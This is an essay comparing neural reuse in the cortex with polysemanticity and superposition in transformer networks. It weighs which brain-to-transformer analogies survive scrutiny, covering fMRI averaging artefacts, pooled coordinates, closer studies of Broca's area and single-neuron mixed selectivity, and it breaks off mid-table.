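# Neural reuse in the cortex and polysemanticity in transformers: which differences matter

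## Shared brain regions, shared network components and how to test the comparison

Neural reuse is the theory that brain circuits established for one purpose take on others, often without losing the first. Polysemanticity is a property of artificial neural networks in which a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In both, a part that an observer expected to have one job has many, so it is hard to explain the whole by listing what each part does. Cognitive scientists were debating this problem well before the first transformer, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, appeared in 2017. They drew definite conclusions about how a system with shared parts must work. Whether those conclusions also hold for transformers depends on which differences between a brain and a transformer matter.

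Ideas have moved between the two fields before, with mixed results. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, urge interpretability researchers to learn from cognitive science. They also point to an assumption that misled both fields. Some neuroscientists once proposed "gnostic cells", neurons that fire only for one very specific concept, such as one's grandmother. Researchers who interpret networks one neuron at a time also assume that each neuron represents one concept, and polysemantic neurons contradict this. A hypothesis about how brains encode images proved more useful. It led to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set.

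### Reuse in the cortex

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Neuroscientists have no single agreed way to divide it into regions. One widely used scheme has 66 large regions, and a finer version has 998 small ones, each containing millions of neurons. For a long time, researchers worked from the simplifying assumption that each region has a speciality, so a map of the cortex could show vision in one place and language in another.

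In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson collected the evidence against that picture and proposed a replacement. His opening example is Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. Experimenters have also found it active when people prepare a movement, put actions in order, recognise or imitate another person's actions, imagine a human body in motion, or listen to music.

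To make sense of such lists, Anderson separates a circuit's working, the low-level operation it performs on whatever input reaches it, from its uses, the tasks that operation serves. For example, a sorting procedure in a computer program can order letters or numbers, and someone who had only seen it run on a list of addresses would be wrong to call it an address procedure. On this view, language is one use of Broca's area, and a correct name for the area's working would also have to fit movement and music.

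We can't infer that name from the list of tasks, or how the area came to do them. Anderson reports a proposal by Müller and Basho that the area already did sensorimotor work that language needed, which made it a suitable building block when language emerged. He finds this reasonable, and also thinks the area's role in music may have come later and may draw on something the area acquired from its work in language.

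A less famous case has stronger evidence. A site in the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, is active both in arithmetic and in awareness of one's own fingers. When surgeons stimulated the site directly, patients lost the ability to calculate and the sense of which finger was which. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation through the skull disturbed both finger awareness and the comparison of magnitudes. One explanation is that children count on their fingers, which causes the supporting circuits to overlap. Penner-Wilger and Anderson suggested instead that the circuit does something both tasks can use, perhaps providing an array for storing items. Their suggestion is an example of a hypothesis about a working, because a storage array is not specific to fingers or numbers.

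Neural reuse differs from plasticity in the usual sense, such as the brain's ability to reorganise itself after an injury. A circuit can acquire a new use long after its first one is established, without any damage and with little internal change, and may only need to work with different circuits to do so.

### Five claims about shared parts

Anderson's version of the theory, the massive redeployment hypothesis, starts from the idea that natural selection will often favor reusing existing components for new tasks over developing new circuits from scratch. The hypothesis and his defence of it yield five claims. Each has different support, which matters as much as the claim itself when someone proposes to apply the claim to a different kind of system.

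*Many uses* is the claim that a typical part serves several tasks of different kinds. Anderson bases it on 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, such as vision, language and emotion. A typical large region was active in nine of these domains. Anderson thinks the brain is more like a boom-box than a hi-fi system. The owner of a hi-fi system can replace the speakers without changing the tape deck, but the functions of a boom-box share knobs and chips, so a change that improves the radio may well alter the tape player.

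*Stable working* is the claim that a part performs the same operation in each of its uses. No scan shows this directly. Anderson infers it, partly from the resources that long connections in a brain require, and claims only that a region "may perform a similar information-processing operation" in each arrangement. The rival view is that a small region is locally poly-functional, meaning it can perform almost any operation a task requires. Anderson associates this view with some advocates of connectionist models, which represent thinking as the activity of networks of simple units.

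Tasks may also differ more in how they combine shared parts than in which parts they use, which is called *recombination*. Anderson supports this with the finding that different task domains activate overlapping sets of regions, but each domain has its own pattern of which regions are active together. Anderson also argues that the same parts, put together in the same way, will give the same result, so two tasks that use the same parts must combine them differently. This argument assumes stable working. If a region could switch operations between tasks, two tasks might use the same regions in the same arrangement and still produce different results.

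*Separate timing* is Anderson's answer to defenders of a modular mind, one composed of largely independent subsystems. They can object that a brain of shared parts would suffer disabling interference whenever two tasks needed the same circuit. Anderson replies that demands on a shared part rarely coincide, because an animal seldom faces all its problems at once. Bad weather rarely arrives together with predators, a chance to mate and a food shortage, and when demands do compete, one of them usually has clear priority. If this is right, interference should grow when demands are less spread out in time. Anderson sees this happening in laboratory experiments designed to provoke interference, and at the controls of sophisticated machinery, where overload can be deadly.

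Finally, older parts have more uses, because they were available for longer while new abilities evolved. To check this, Anderson had to assume that areas at the back of the brain are older than areas at the front, which he calls an oversimplification. He found a modest correlation in the expected direction.

### Sharing in a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it, so at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, gives the standard account of the parts that make these additions.

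An attention head moves information between token positions. For each token, it weights the tokens it can draw on, combines information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

A feedforward layer consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds an offset, and applies a nonlinear function, which in the original transformer sets negative values to zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds back to the stream. In symbols, a neuron with input weights *w*, offset *b* and output vector *v* adds σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) *v* to the stream *h*, where σ is the nonlinear function. Heads and neurons are both components, parts that the architecture fixes. Comparing a component with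 a cortical region involves a large mismatch of scale, since the region has millions of cells and the activation of an artificial neuron at one position is a single number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a vector inside the network can have. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. They add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

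They also count a neuron that responds to two distinct concepts as polysemantic only if intervening on its activation affects the model's behaviour with respect to both. A scan that shows one region active in two tasks would not meet this causal standard, but the stimulation of the angular gyrus comes close.

The features that activate a polysemantic neuron may only appear unrelated, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no name. For example, an observer might call a neuron polysemantic because it fires on both cooking recipes and laboratory protocols, when it tracks one thing, instructions for combining measured quantities. Anderson warns against the same mistake in the cortex, where an observer can count a region's uses but miss its working, the operation it performs in all of them.

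Superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of any active features whose directions overlap with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this error interference.

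Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Suppose feature A raises one neuron's activation by 0.8 and a second neuron's by 0.6, while feature B lowers the first by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.8. The second neuron looks polysemantic because it responds to both features. But there are no more features than neurons, and the feature directions, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), are at right angles to each other, though not aligned with the individual neurons. Adding 0.8 times the first activation to 0.6 times the second therefore gives the exact value of A, whatever the value of B. For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition based on the directions of features rather than on what single neurons respond to. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and co-workers in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give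 each feature its own.

The reason for the sharing matters for the comparison with the cortex. When features outnumber dimensions, they share neurons because dimensions are scarce, which at least resembles the economy that Anderson attributes to evolution. Sharing can also occur only because the feature directions are tilted relative to the neurons. Dimensions are not scarce in that case, and describing the same activations along different axes removes the sharing. Counting how many features each neuron responds to doesn't distinguish the two cases.

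### When a difference defeats an analogy

Inferring something about transformers from a fact about brains is an argument by analogy. In the general form described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source domain resembles a target domain in known respects and has some further property, so the target plausibly has that property or a similar one. Here the source is the cortex, the target is the transformer, and the further property is one of the five claims.

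The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied the usual vocabulary in 1921. The positive analogy comprises the respects in which the domains are known to be alike, the negative analogy the respects in which they are known to differ. The neutral analogy covers whatever people accept about the source without yet knowing whether it has a counterpart in the target. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in work of 1966, set such arguments out in two columns, one for each domain. A few lines of the table for brains and transformers would look like this:

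| Cortex | Transformer | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| A region takes part in several tasks | A component responds to several features | Positive |
| Long connections cost more than short ones | The architecture puts no price on distance | Negative |
| Regions appeared at different times in evolution | All components exist before training begins | Negative |
| A region performs one operation in all its uses (if Anderson is right) | Not known in general | Neutral |

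Counting similarities and differences, a rule with versions going back to Aristotle, is not a sound way to judge an analogy, because either can be irrelevant to the conclusion. Peter Achinstein pointed out a formal similarity between swans and line segments: "has the same colour as" behaves among swans just as "is congruent with" behaves among segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent segments do. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, beginning with the number of dimensions. Yet because the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, it is reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

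Hesse's remedy was to require a causal connection, within the source, between the known likenesses and the property that the argument transfers. She also required that no essential property of the source be among the known differences. The old comparison of heat with a flowing fluid failed this second requirement once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. The requirement is weak because Hesse asked what is essential to the comparison as a whole, before anyone has said which conclusion it is to support. On a strict reading, the comparison of rectangles with boxes would also fail.

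Paul Bartha's articulation model, from 2010, fixes this by starting from the conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a good argument by analogy meets two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further property. This may be a cause, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. The critical features are the ones the connection in the source depends on. For the rectangles, these are the concepts and assumptions that the proof uses. A critic of the guess about boxes has to show that one of them has no counterpart in three dimensions, so the extra corners of a box are relevant only if the proof mentions corners.

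John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can justify analogical inferences. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, reports Norton's view that each inference is supported by a local fact about the two systems rather than by a formal schema. The disagreement changes little for brains and transformers. On either account, the question "does neuroscience carry over to transformers?" is too broad to answer, and researchers have to examine each claim separately to find out what supports it.

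### The test for a relevant difference

Bartha's scheme gives a test for the five claims. The prior association is the reason to believe a claim about brains, and the critical features are the features that reason relies on. So a difference between brains and transformers stops a claim from carrying over to transformers only if the reason to believe it about brains relies on a feature that transformers lack.

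A blocked claim has lost its support from the cortex, but evidence from transformers may still show that it is true of them. A claim can also have several supports, as recombination does, and a difference that removes one may leave another intact. If a claim passes the test, the analogy gives only a reason to take it seriously and investigate it.

The most obvious difference is that brains consist of living cells, while transformers run on silicon chips. This difference alone does not block the claim of recombination. Anderson's evidence for that claim is that task domains draw on overlapping brain regions in distinctive patterns of joint activity. Inferring recombination from this finding requires parts, tasks and a way to tell which parts are active together, and a transformer has all of these. Cells also bring other properties, such as noise and the space and energy that long connections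 require, and each of these needs to be examined separately against each claim.

Brain areas and transformer components have seriously different histories, which threatens the claim that older components acquire more uses. Anderson argues that some cortical areas evolved earlier than others and were already available while later abilities were evolving, so they had more occasions to acquire uses. Each step relies on the areas having appeared at different times. In an ordinary transformer, engineers fix the number of layers, heads and neurons in advance, and every component is present from the first step of training and available for every task from then on. No component is older than any other, so Anderson's reasoning can't support the claim for transformers, however many other similarities there are.

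"Old" could instead describe the components that settle into a function early in training. Some components may settle earlier than others, and the early ones may later gain more uses. That would be a new claim, and the evidence for it would have to come from studying transformers during training.

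## How brain imaging can make separate neurons look like one shared region

Most of the evidence for neural reuse comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task. Getting from firing neurons to a published result takes several steps, each of which combines signals from more neurons, more tissue or more people, and any of them can make two separate groups of neurons look like one shared region. Researchers don't have this problem with transformers, because they can read the activation of every artificial neuron exactly. If a claim about brains depends on combining signals in this way, it gives no reason to expect the same of transformers.

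### From firing neurons to a voxel

The brain stores little energy, so blood flow rises where neurons become more active. The fresh blood brings more oxygen than the neurons use, which lowers the concentration of oxygen-poor haemoglobin. Oxygen-poor haemoglobin weakens the magnetic resonance signal, so the signal rises as its concentration falls. Marchant, Ferris and colleagues (2024), in *Mesoscale Brain Mapping*, describe how this signal can misplace the activity because large veins on the surface of the cortex can dominate it. Blood flow in those veins changes at a different place and time from flow in the small vessels near the active neurons.

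Jonathan Polimeni's group showed people a pattern designed to activate an M-shaped patch of the first visual area. The researchers used a powerful scanner at 1 mm resolution and sampled only the deeper layers of the cortex, away from the surface veins. This improved localisation by about 40%, and the M appeared in the image. The signal was weaker, though, because sensitivity in the deep layers was about half that at the surface. Marchant and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the scanner or the blood supply now limits the detail.

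The scanner divides the brain into voxels, the smallest volumes it distinguishes, and records one number per voxel at each moment. Published estimates of how many neurons a voxel holds differ. Sapountzis, Schluppeck and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis*, give many thousands for a typical voxel, while Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, gives hundreds of thousands.

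The number of neurons in a voxel can be estimated from their density. *Spatial ICA reveals functional activity hidden from traditional fMRI GLM-based analyses* (Xu, Potenza and Calhoun, 2013) cites a figure of 25,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, from a review by Roth and Dicke. A cube 3 mm on a side, a common voxel size, has a volume of 27 cubic millimetres and would hold between 675,000 and 810,000 neurons if cortex filled it. Density varies across the cortex and many voxels also contain other tissue, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude.

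The neurons in a single voxel do not all respond alike. In the primary visual cortex of primates, neurons that prefer edges of the same orientation cluster in columns about half a millimetre wide, so a 3 mm voxel spans about six columns in each direction along the surface.

Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire at 10 Hz (ten times a second) during task A and are silent during task B, while the other half do the reverse. No neuron serves both tasks, but the average firing rate is 5 Hz during each. If the signal follows that average, the voxel looks the same as one in which every neuron fires at 5 Hz in both tasks.

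Let *r* be the list of firing rates and *y* the list of voxel signals. Then *y* = *Mr*, where the matrix *M* gives each neuron's contribution to each voxel. If a voxel's signal is the average of two neurons' rates, *M* is (½, ½). The specialised neurons have the rates (10, 0) in task A and (0, 10) in task B, and the shared ones have (5, 5) in both. *M* turns all of these into 5. The difference between (10, 0) and (5, 5) is (5, −5), which *M* turns into zero, so no later analysis of that voxel's average can recover it. A human brain has 80 to 100 billion neurons and a scan has far fewer voxels, so many differences in firing do not change *y*.

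The linear formula is a simplification. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how small circuits with different patterns of activity combine to change the blood supply. But any measurement that gives one number for a mixed group of neurons can make separate neurons look like one shared region.

Averaging can also hide a response. If some neurons in a voxel fire faster during a task and others fire more slowly, the changes may cancel. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to spot visual targets. The researchers used independent component analysis, a statistical method that tries to separate the mixed sources in each voxel's signal. About 78% of the functional regions contained two or more overlapping networks, some of which changed in opposite directions. A standard analysis of the same data found activation in only about 12% as much area as the component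 analysis did. A count of the tasks that activate a region can therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Mixing by the scanner and mixing by the network

A similar equation describes a transformer. If *f* lists the strengths of the features in an input and *a* lists the activations of some neurons, then *a* = *Wf*, where each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, such as (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier example. This is also an idealisation, because it assumes that the features' contributions add linearly.

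The algebra is the same. When features outnumber neurons, different lists *f* can give the same *a*, just as different firing rates can give the same *y*. However, *M* describes the scanner and the blood supply it relies on. Cells elsewhere in the brain receive signals from individual neurons, not the average of a voxel, so in the worked example they can still distinguish task A from task B. A better scanner would change *M* but not the firing rates.

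*W* is part of the network, learned in training, and the numbers in *a* are what these neurons pass on to the rest of the model. If two combinations of features give the same *a*, no later computation that depends on *a* alone can distinguish them. A better instrument would not help, because the researcher already has the exact values. The polysemanticity of a single artificial neuron therefore can't come from averaging over neurons, though the apparent sharing of a brain region can.

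Researchers use independent component analysis to undo mixing that the measurement introduced, so if it finds separate sources in a voxel, the apparent sharing may have been an artefact. They use a sparse autoencoder to describe a mixture that the model itself computes with, so even if it finds two separate features in a neuron, the neuron still carries both.

A closer counterpart of a voxel would be the average activation of thousands of artificial neurons. This average would respond to many tasks even if each neuron responded to only one thing. Researchers can compute it to simulate a scan of a language model.

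### Smoothing and the alignment of different brains

After a scan, researchers commonly smooth the data to reduce noise, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell curve, whose width is the distance between the two points where the weight is half its maximum. With a filter 8 mm wide, tissue 4 mm from the centre counts half as much as tissue at the centre. A voxel near the border between two areas then shows activity from both, even if its own neurons all belong to one.

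Researchers next combine scans from different people. Because brains differ in shape, they stretch each scan to fit a common template and then average the values at each position. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) explain in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* why this fails where areas with different functions lie close together. The language areas border areas for perceiving and articulating speech and areas that serve other kinds of thought. The exact position, size and shape of the language areas vary from person to person, so one position in the template often corresponds to different functional areas in different people.

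Suppose a position in the template brain falls inside a language area in twelve of twenty people and inside a neighbouring area, active in arithmetic, in the other eight. The group average at that position shows a response to both language and arithmetic, although no one in the group has cortex there that responds to both. Smaller voxels would not prevent this error, because even recordings of single neurons would show it if researchers averaged them by position in the template.

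Language areas appear less selective when researchers use the same template voxels for everyone than when they locate the areas in each person. *The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, attributes this difference to the voxels the template includes. Some don't respond to language in a given person, which lowers the response to sentences. Others may belong to a neighbouring network that is active in many demanding tasks, which raises the response to a memory test.

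### Pooling thousands of published coordinates

Anderson also combined published results from many laboratories to reach his figure of nine domains for a typical region. His database held 2,603 fMRI experiments from 824 articles. Each experiment compared a task with a control task and reported the coordinates where activity differed. This subtraction matters to his case because a language experiment also involves seeing words, and without a suitable control every visual area would appear to process language.

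Anderson kept the experiments that belonged to exactly one of his eleven domains. He assigned each coordinate to the region with the nearest centre, leaving out any more than 13 mm away. This left 1,469 experiments with 10,701 coordinates. He did the count with two different ways of dividing the cortex into regions, to answer the objection that his regions were simply large.

| | 66 large regions | 998 small regions |
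|---|---|---|
| Regions active in at least one domain | 66 | 968 |
| Regions active in two or more domains | 65 | 889 |
| Average number of domains per active region | 9.09 | 4.32 |

Anderson concludes that even fairly small regions typically serve several domains. Most of the small regions did appear in more than one domain, but the average number fell by more than half. This fall does not prove that the sharing was an artefact, because the small regions received only about eleven coordinates each and so had fewer chances to collect domains. It does show that a count such as "nine domains" depends on the size of the regions and the number of experiments, and is not a fixed property of a piece of cortex.

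The small regions are also large enough that two separate areas could easily fit inside one. Each covers about 1.5 square centimetres of the cortical surface, the area of a square roughly 12 mm on a side.

Dividing the cortex more finely would not solve the problem, because the coordinates already contain errors from the earlier steps. Each coordinate usually comes from a group average, and different experiments scanned different people. In a hypothetical case, area P is active only in task A, and area Q, 9 mm away, is active only in task B. If published coordinates scatter around the true centres with a standard deviation of 5 mm along the line between them, a border drawn halfway between the areas puts about 18% of each task's coordinates on the wrong side.

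A region counts as active in a domain if even one coordinate falls in it. With ten experiments on task B, each reporting one coordinate, the chance that at least one falls on P's side is about 87%. With thirty experiments, it is over 99%. Under this counting rule, more data makes false sharing more likely. Using smaller regions does not reduce the 5 mm scatter, so some coordinates would still be assigned to the wrong region.

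Constable raises a related objection to dividing the cortex into ever smaller regions. Even with brain maps of as many as 5,000 regions, researchers can tell which task a person is doing from how the regions' boundaries shift. He expects the problem to persist down to the single neuron.

Anderson considered whether the overlaps might instead come from experimenters assigning their tasks to the wrong domains. In unpublished work, he and Anthony Chemero looked for another way of grouping the experiments that would remove the overlaps, and found none. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about domains, but it doesn't address misplaced coordinates, which would produce overlaps under almost any grouping.

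Separate neurons could also produce the patterns of joint activity that Anderson cites as evidence for recombination. Suppose that region X contains one group of cells connected to region Y and another group connected to region Z. If task A uses the first group and task B the second, X will be active with Y during task A and with Z during task B. On a scan, the brain would appear to have combined one shared part in two ways, when it had used two neighbouring parts.

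A stable working requires a part that is the same in each use. If two tasks use separate groups of neurons in region X, those groups may perform quite different operations. The tasks also would not compete for the same cells, so they would not need separate timing to prevent interference. The correlation between a region's age and its number of uses relies on the same kind of count as the figure of nine domains.

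Pooled scans support these claims for brain regions, but applying them to circuits or cells requires a further argument. The claims could still be true at those finer scales. The electrical stimulation of the angular gyrus is better evidence because it is causal, but its resolution is also limited, since current spreads through tissue and can disturb neighbouring groups of neurons together.

### Areas that separated under closer study

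Broca's area was Anderson's opening example of reuse. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, analyzed it separately in each of forty people. They first looked for voxels that responded more to sentences than to lists of pronounceable nonwords, and for voxels that did the opposite. The nonword task was harder, so the second set should include tissue that responds to mental effort in general. The two sets could not overlap, because no voxel can respond both more and less to sentences than to nonwords.

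The informative results therefore come from six other tasks, each performed by 13 to 16 of the participants. The tasks included mental arithmetic, remembering locations or digits, and suppressing an automatic response, and each had an easy and a hard version. The first set, the language voxels, showed little difference between the versions in most tasks. The second set generally responded more to the hard version, whatever the task. At least 90% of the participants had both kinds of subregion, lying side by side.

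Fedorenko and Blank (2020) conclude in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind* that researchers should stop treating Broca's area as one multipurpose unit. They assign one subregion to a network specialised for language and the other to the multiple-demand network, a set of areas active in many difficult tasks. On this account, a list of everything that activates Broca's area mixes the uses of two different parts.

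However, the separation was incomplete. Within the rear part of Broca's area, the language voxels responded more to the hard version than to the easy one in two of the other tasks, remembering digits and the Stroop task, in which people must suppress an automatic response to a word. Both differences were 0.28% of the baseline signal, nearly as large as the 0.32% difference between sentences and nonwords. The experiment did not include music or imitation, which are on Anderson's list, and the researchers left open which subregion those belong to.

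The general subregion is itself shared between arithmetic, spatial memory and the control of automatic responses, as the claim that one region has many uses predicts. The closer study narrowed the sharing to a smaller area and found that much of it does not involve language. But each voxel still held several hundred thousand neurons at the density Xu and colleagues cite, so the general subregion could also be a mixture of specialised neurons.

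A second case is the right temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the right side of the brain. It is active when people reason about what someone else believes, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and when something appears in an unexpected place and attention has to shift. An earlier study by Jason Mitchell compared the two tasks in the same people and reported overlapping activity, which suggested that the tasks share a mental process.

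Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, repeated the comparison with voxels about a fourteenth the volume of those in the earlier study. Twenty-one people read short stories about false beliefs and, as a control, about misleading photographs or maps. They also pressed a button when a target appeared, sometimes on the opposite side from the one an arrow had indicated. Eleven people showed clear activity in both comparisons, and their peak for attention was on average 9 mm above their peak for beliefs, or about two of the earlier study's voxels.

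Only 3% of the active voxels in these people passed the threshold for both tasks. That figure exaggerates the separation, because the attention areas averaged only 52 voxels and the belief areas averaged 268. Even if an average attention area had been entirely inside an average belief area, the overlap would have been only about 19%. Scholz and colleagues also compared areas of nearly equal size in the group average and found a 5% overlap. The distance between the peaks is stronger evidence of separation, because it depends less on how much activity each task produces.

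Each area still responded to the other's task. The voxels chosen for their response to beliefs also distinguished expected from unexpected targets, and the attention voxels distinguished belief stories from the controls. Scholz and colleagues suggest that signal from one area may have spread into the other. That is plausible, but a small number of shared neurons would have the same effect. The distance between the areas has also been open to interpretation. Decety and Lamm had pooled seventy earlier analyses and found peaks 10 mm apart, which they considered consistent with a single area.

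### Different patterns within the same area

When two tasks activate the same voxels and a better map of their borders does not help, researchers can compare the pattern of activity across the voxels. Suppose each neuron in two voxels fires at 10 Hz in one task and not at all in the other. In the first voxel, 60% of the neurons respond to task A and 40% to task B, and in the second the proportions are reversed. If a voxel's signal is the average firing rate of its neurons, task A gives signals of 6 and 4 Hz, and task B gives 4 and 6 Hz. The average over the two voxels is 5 Hz in both tasks, but the patterns differ.

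Sapountzis and colleagues used this approach with three volunteers, who looked at striped patterns tilted in different directions. A computer program learned to tell the directions apart from the activity of up to 100 voxels in each visual area, even though each voxel was several times wider than an orientation column. Small differences in the mix of neurons from voxel to voxel are thought to make this possible.

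They compared the method with adaptation, which relies on the fact that a response weakens after long exposure to the same stimulus. If the same neurons respond to two stimuli, exposure to the first should also weaken the response to the second. The two methods gave closely matching results about which visual areas were most sensitive to orientation, though the pattern method detected smaller differences. Adaptation can miss real specialisation. One earlier study that used it found no orientation-specific effect in the first visual area, even though single cells there prefer particular orientations.

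Scans had shown that pain and social rejection activate some of the same brain areas, which encouraged the idea that rejection literally hurts. In a well-known application of pattern analysis, Woo and co-workers compared the activity patterns for the two in 2014. According to *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, pain and rejection produced different patterns within the areas they shared, which points to separable representations in the same place.

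*Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* gives an idea of how separate the patterns are. It compared scans of 165 people in pain with two patterns from earlier research, one associated with pain and the other with rejection. The average correlation was 0.074 with the pain pattern and 0.017 with the rejection pattern. The match with pain was about four times as strong, but the match with rejection was still reliably above zero.

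Two tasks can produce different patterns even when they use the same neurons. In the two-voxel example, suppose instead that every neuron serves both tasks. Those in the first voxel fire at 6 Hz in task A and 4 Hz in task B, and those in the second do the reverse. The signals are again 6 and 4 in task A, and 4 and 6 in task B. Different patterns show that some neurons respond differently in the two tasks, but those neurons may still serve both.

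Sam Norman-Haignere and co-workers went further in 2015, using a method called voxel decomposition to study responses to sounds. It treats each voxel's responses to a large set of sounds as a weighted sum of a few response profiles, which all the voxels share in different proportions. A voxel that responds to both speech and music might therefore combine a speech profile with a music profile. The method estimates the profiles and weights that best account for all the voxels together, without using labels for which sounds are speech or music.

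According to *Beyond the Brain Song*, a review of a book on music and the brain, this research points to an area of the temporal lobe that responds only to music. *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex* reports that when researchers trained artificial neural networks to recognise speech and music, the best design processed them in separate pathways. This agrees with scans of the human auditory cortex beyond its primary area. But a profile recovered by decomposition is a statistical estimate and doesn't identify the cells that produce it.

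Other methods still find extensive overlap between speech and music. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* used electrodes inside the brains of 18 patients and classified most regions as shared in high-frequency activity. A region counted as shared if it contained a mixture of recording sites, including some selective for speech and others selective for music. Neighbouring sites with different selectivity could therefore again appear as one shared region.

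*The relationship between the neural computations for speech and music perception* pooled 80 imaging studies of music and 91 of speech. It found overlap in the rear part of Broca's area and a preference for speech in the part in front of it, at least when people only listened. Pooled coordinates are imprecise, but the overlap has some independent support from the study of individuals, in which the language voxels towards the rear were less selective.

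### The case against a separate language network

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject the conclusion that closer study reveals specialised areas. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter responding to the 2024 review by Fedorenko and colleagues, they argue that averaging produces the apparent specialisation. They find it implausible that the language network would still understand language if it were removed from the brain and fed text in a vat, and they take this as a sign that the network is not self-contained.

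They also object to the localiser, a short test that finds each person's language areas, for example by comparing responses to sentences and nonwords. They consider it circular to define the network by its response to language and then test the same areas for selectivity to language. *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain* similarly argues that researchers need to define what is specific to language before they look for it. Reading sentences and then answering a memory question involves much more than language, so the areas found this way may serve many different functions.

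Part of this objection can be answered. Choosing voxels by their response to sentences does not determine how they will respond to arithmetic, which the 2012 study of Broca's area measured in separate tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report in their review that localisers find much the same areas whether people read or listen, and whether the control is nonwords, muffled speech or speech played backwards. Scans of people at rest, with no language task, show a similar network. These results make it unlikely that the choice of comparison created the network, but they do not settle whether it is specific to language or also contributes to tasks nobody has tested.

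The objection about averaging is harder to answer. Drijvers and colleagues point out that language researchers average over many different aspects of language and over tens of thousands of voxels, with both positive and negative responses. When researchers separately study aspects such as different kinds of sentence structure, they find activity across the whole brain. Drijvers and colleagues propose that the usual language areas are well-connected hubs that coordinate a changing set of other regions. Averaging would then preserve the hubs, which take part every time, and hide the other regions, which vary with context.

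The same algebra that weakens the evidence for sharing also supports this criticism. In the front part of Broca's area, the language voxels responded almost equally, on average, to hard and easy arithmetic. Difficulty may not affect any of their neurons, or harder sums may make some fire faster and others more slowly. Both possibilities give the same average, so distinguishing them requires recordings from individual neurons.

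## Reuse that remains when single neurons are recorded

A thin electrode can record the spikes of a single neuron, which avoids the averaging that makes a voxel hard to interpret. If the neuron responds in two tasks, the neuron itself is shared, provided the software correctly separated its spikes from its neighbours'. Doctors seldom have a medical reason to place such electrodes in people, so most of the evidence comes from monkeys and mice. Each animal knows only a few tasks, because a demanding one can take months to teach.

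Even so, tasks probably share cells. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled cells in its prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and control, take part. If each cell could serve only one task, two tasks would occupy 80% of the cells and a third would not fit. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, conclude that cells must do more than one thing. This follows only if each new task needs as many cells as the first and takes none from earlier tasks. Otherwise, specialised cells could be enough, so researchers have to count how many cells the tasks share.

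### How one neuron can mix two variables

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on several task variables or their combinations. Suppose *x* and *y* are two variables that can each be 0 or 1. One formula covers every way in which a firing rate *r* can depend on them:

*r* = *b* + α*x* + β*y* + γ*xy*

Here *b* is the baseline rate, α and β are the effects of *x* and *y* alone, and γ is the extra change when *x* and *y* are both 1. In a cell with pure selectivity, only one of α and β is nonzero, and γ is zero. In a linear mixed cell, α and β are both nonzero and γ is zero, so changing *x* has the same effect whatever *y* is. In a nonlinear mixed cell, γ is nonzero, so the effect of one variable depends on the other.

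The γ term makes some tasks much easier. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B, waits, then sees A or B, and must release a lever only if the two pictures differ. Let *x* be 0 if the first picture was A and 1 if it was B, and define *y* the same way for the second picture. The monkey should release the lever when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1, a rule called exclusive-or.

A linear readout multiplies each cell's rate by a fixed weight, adds the results and responds if the total passes a threshold. The table gives the rates of three cells, in spikes per second, and the total for a readout that adds the rates of the two pure cells and subtracts twice the rate of the nonlinear cell.

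| First and second picture | Pure cell for *x* | Pure cell for *y* | Nonlinear cell | Readout total |
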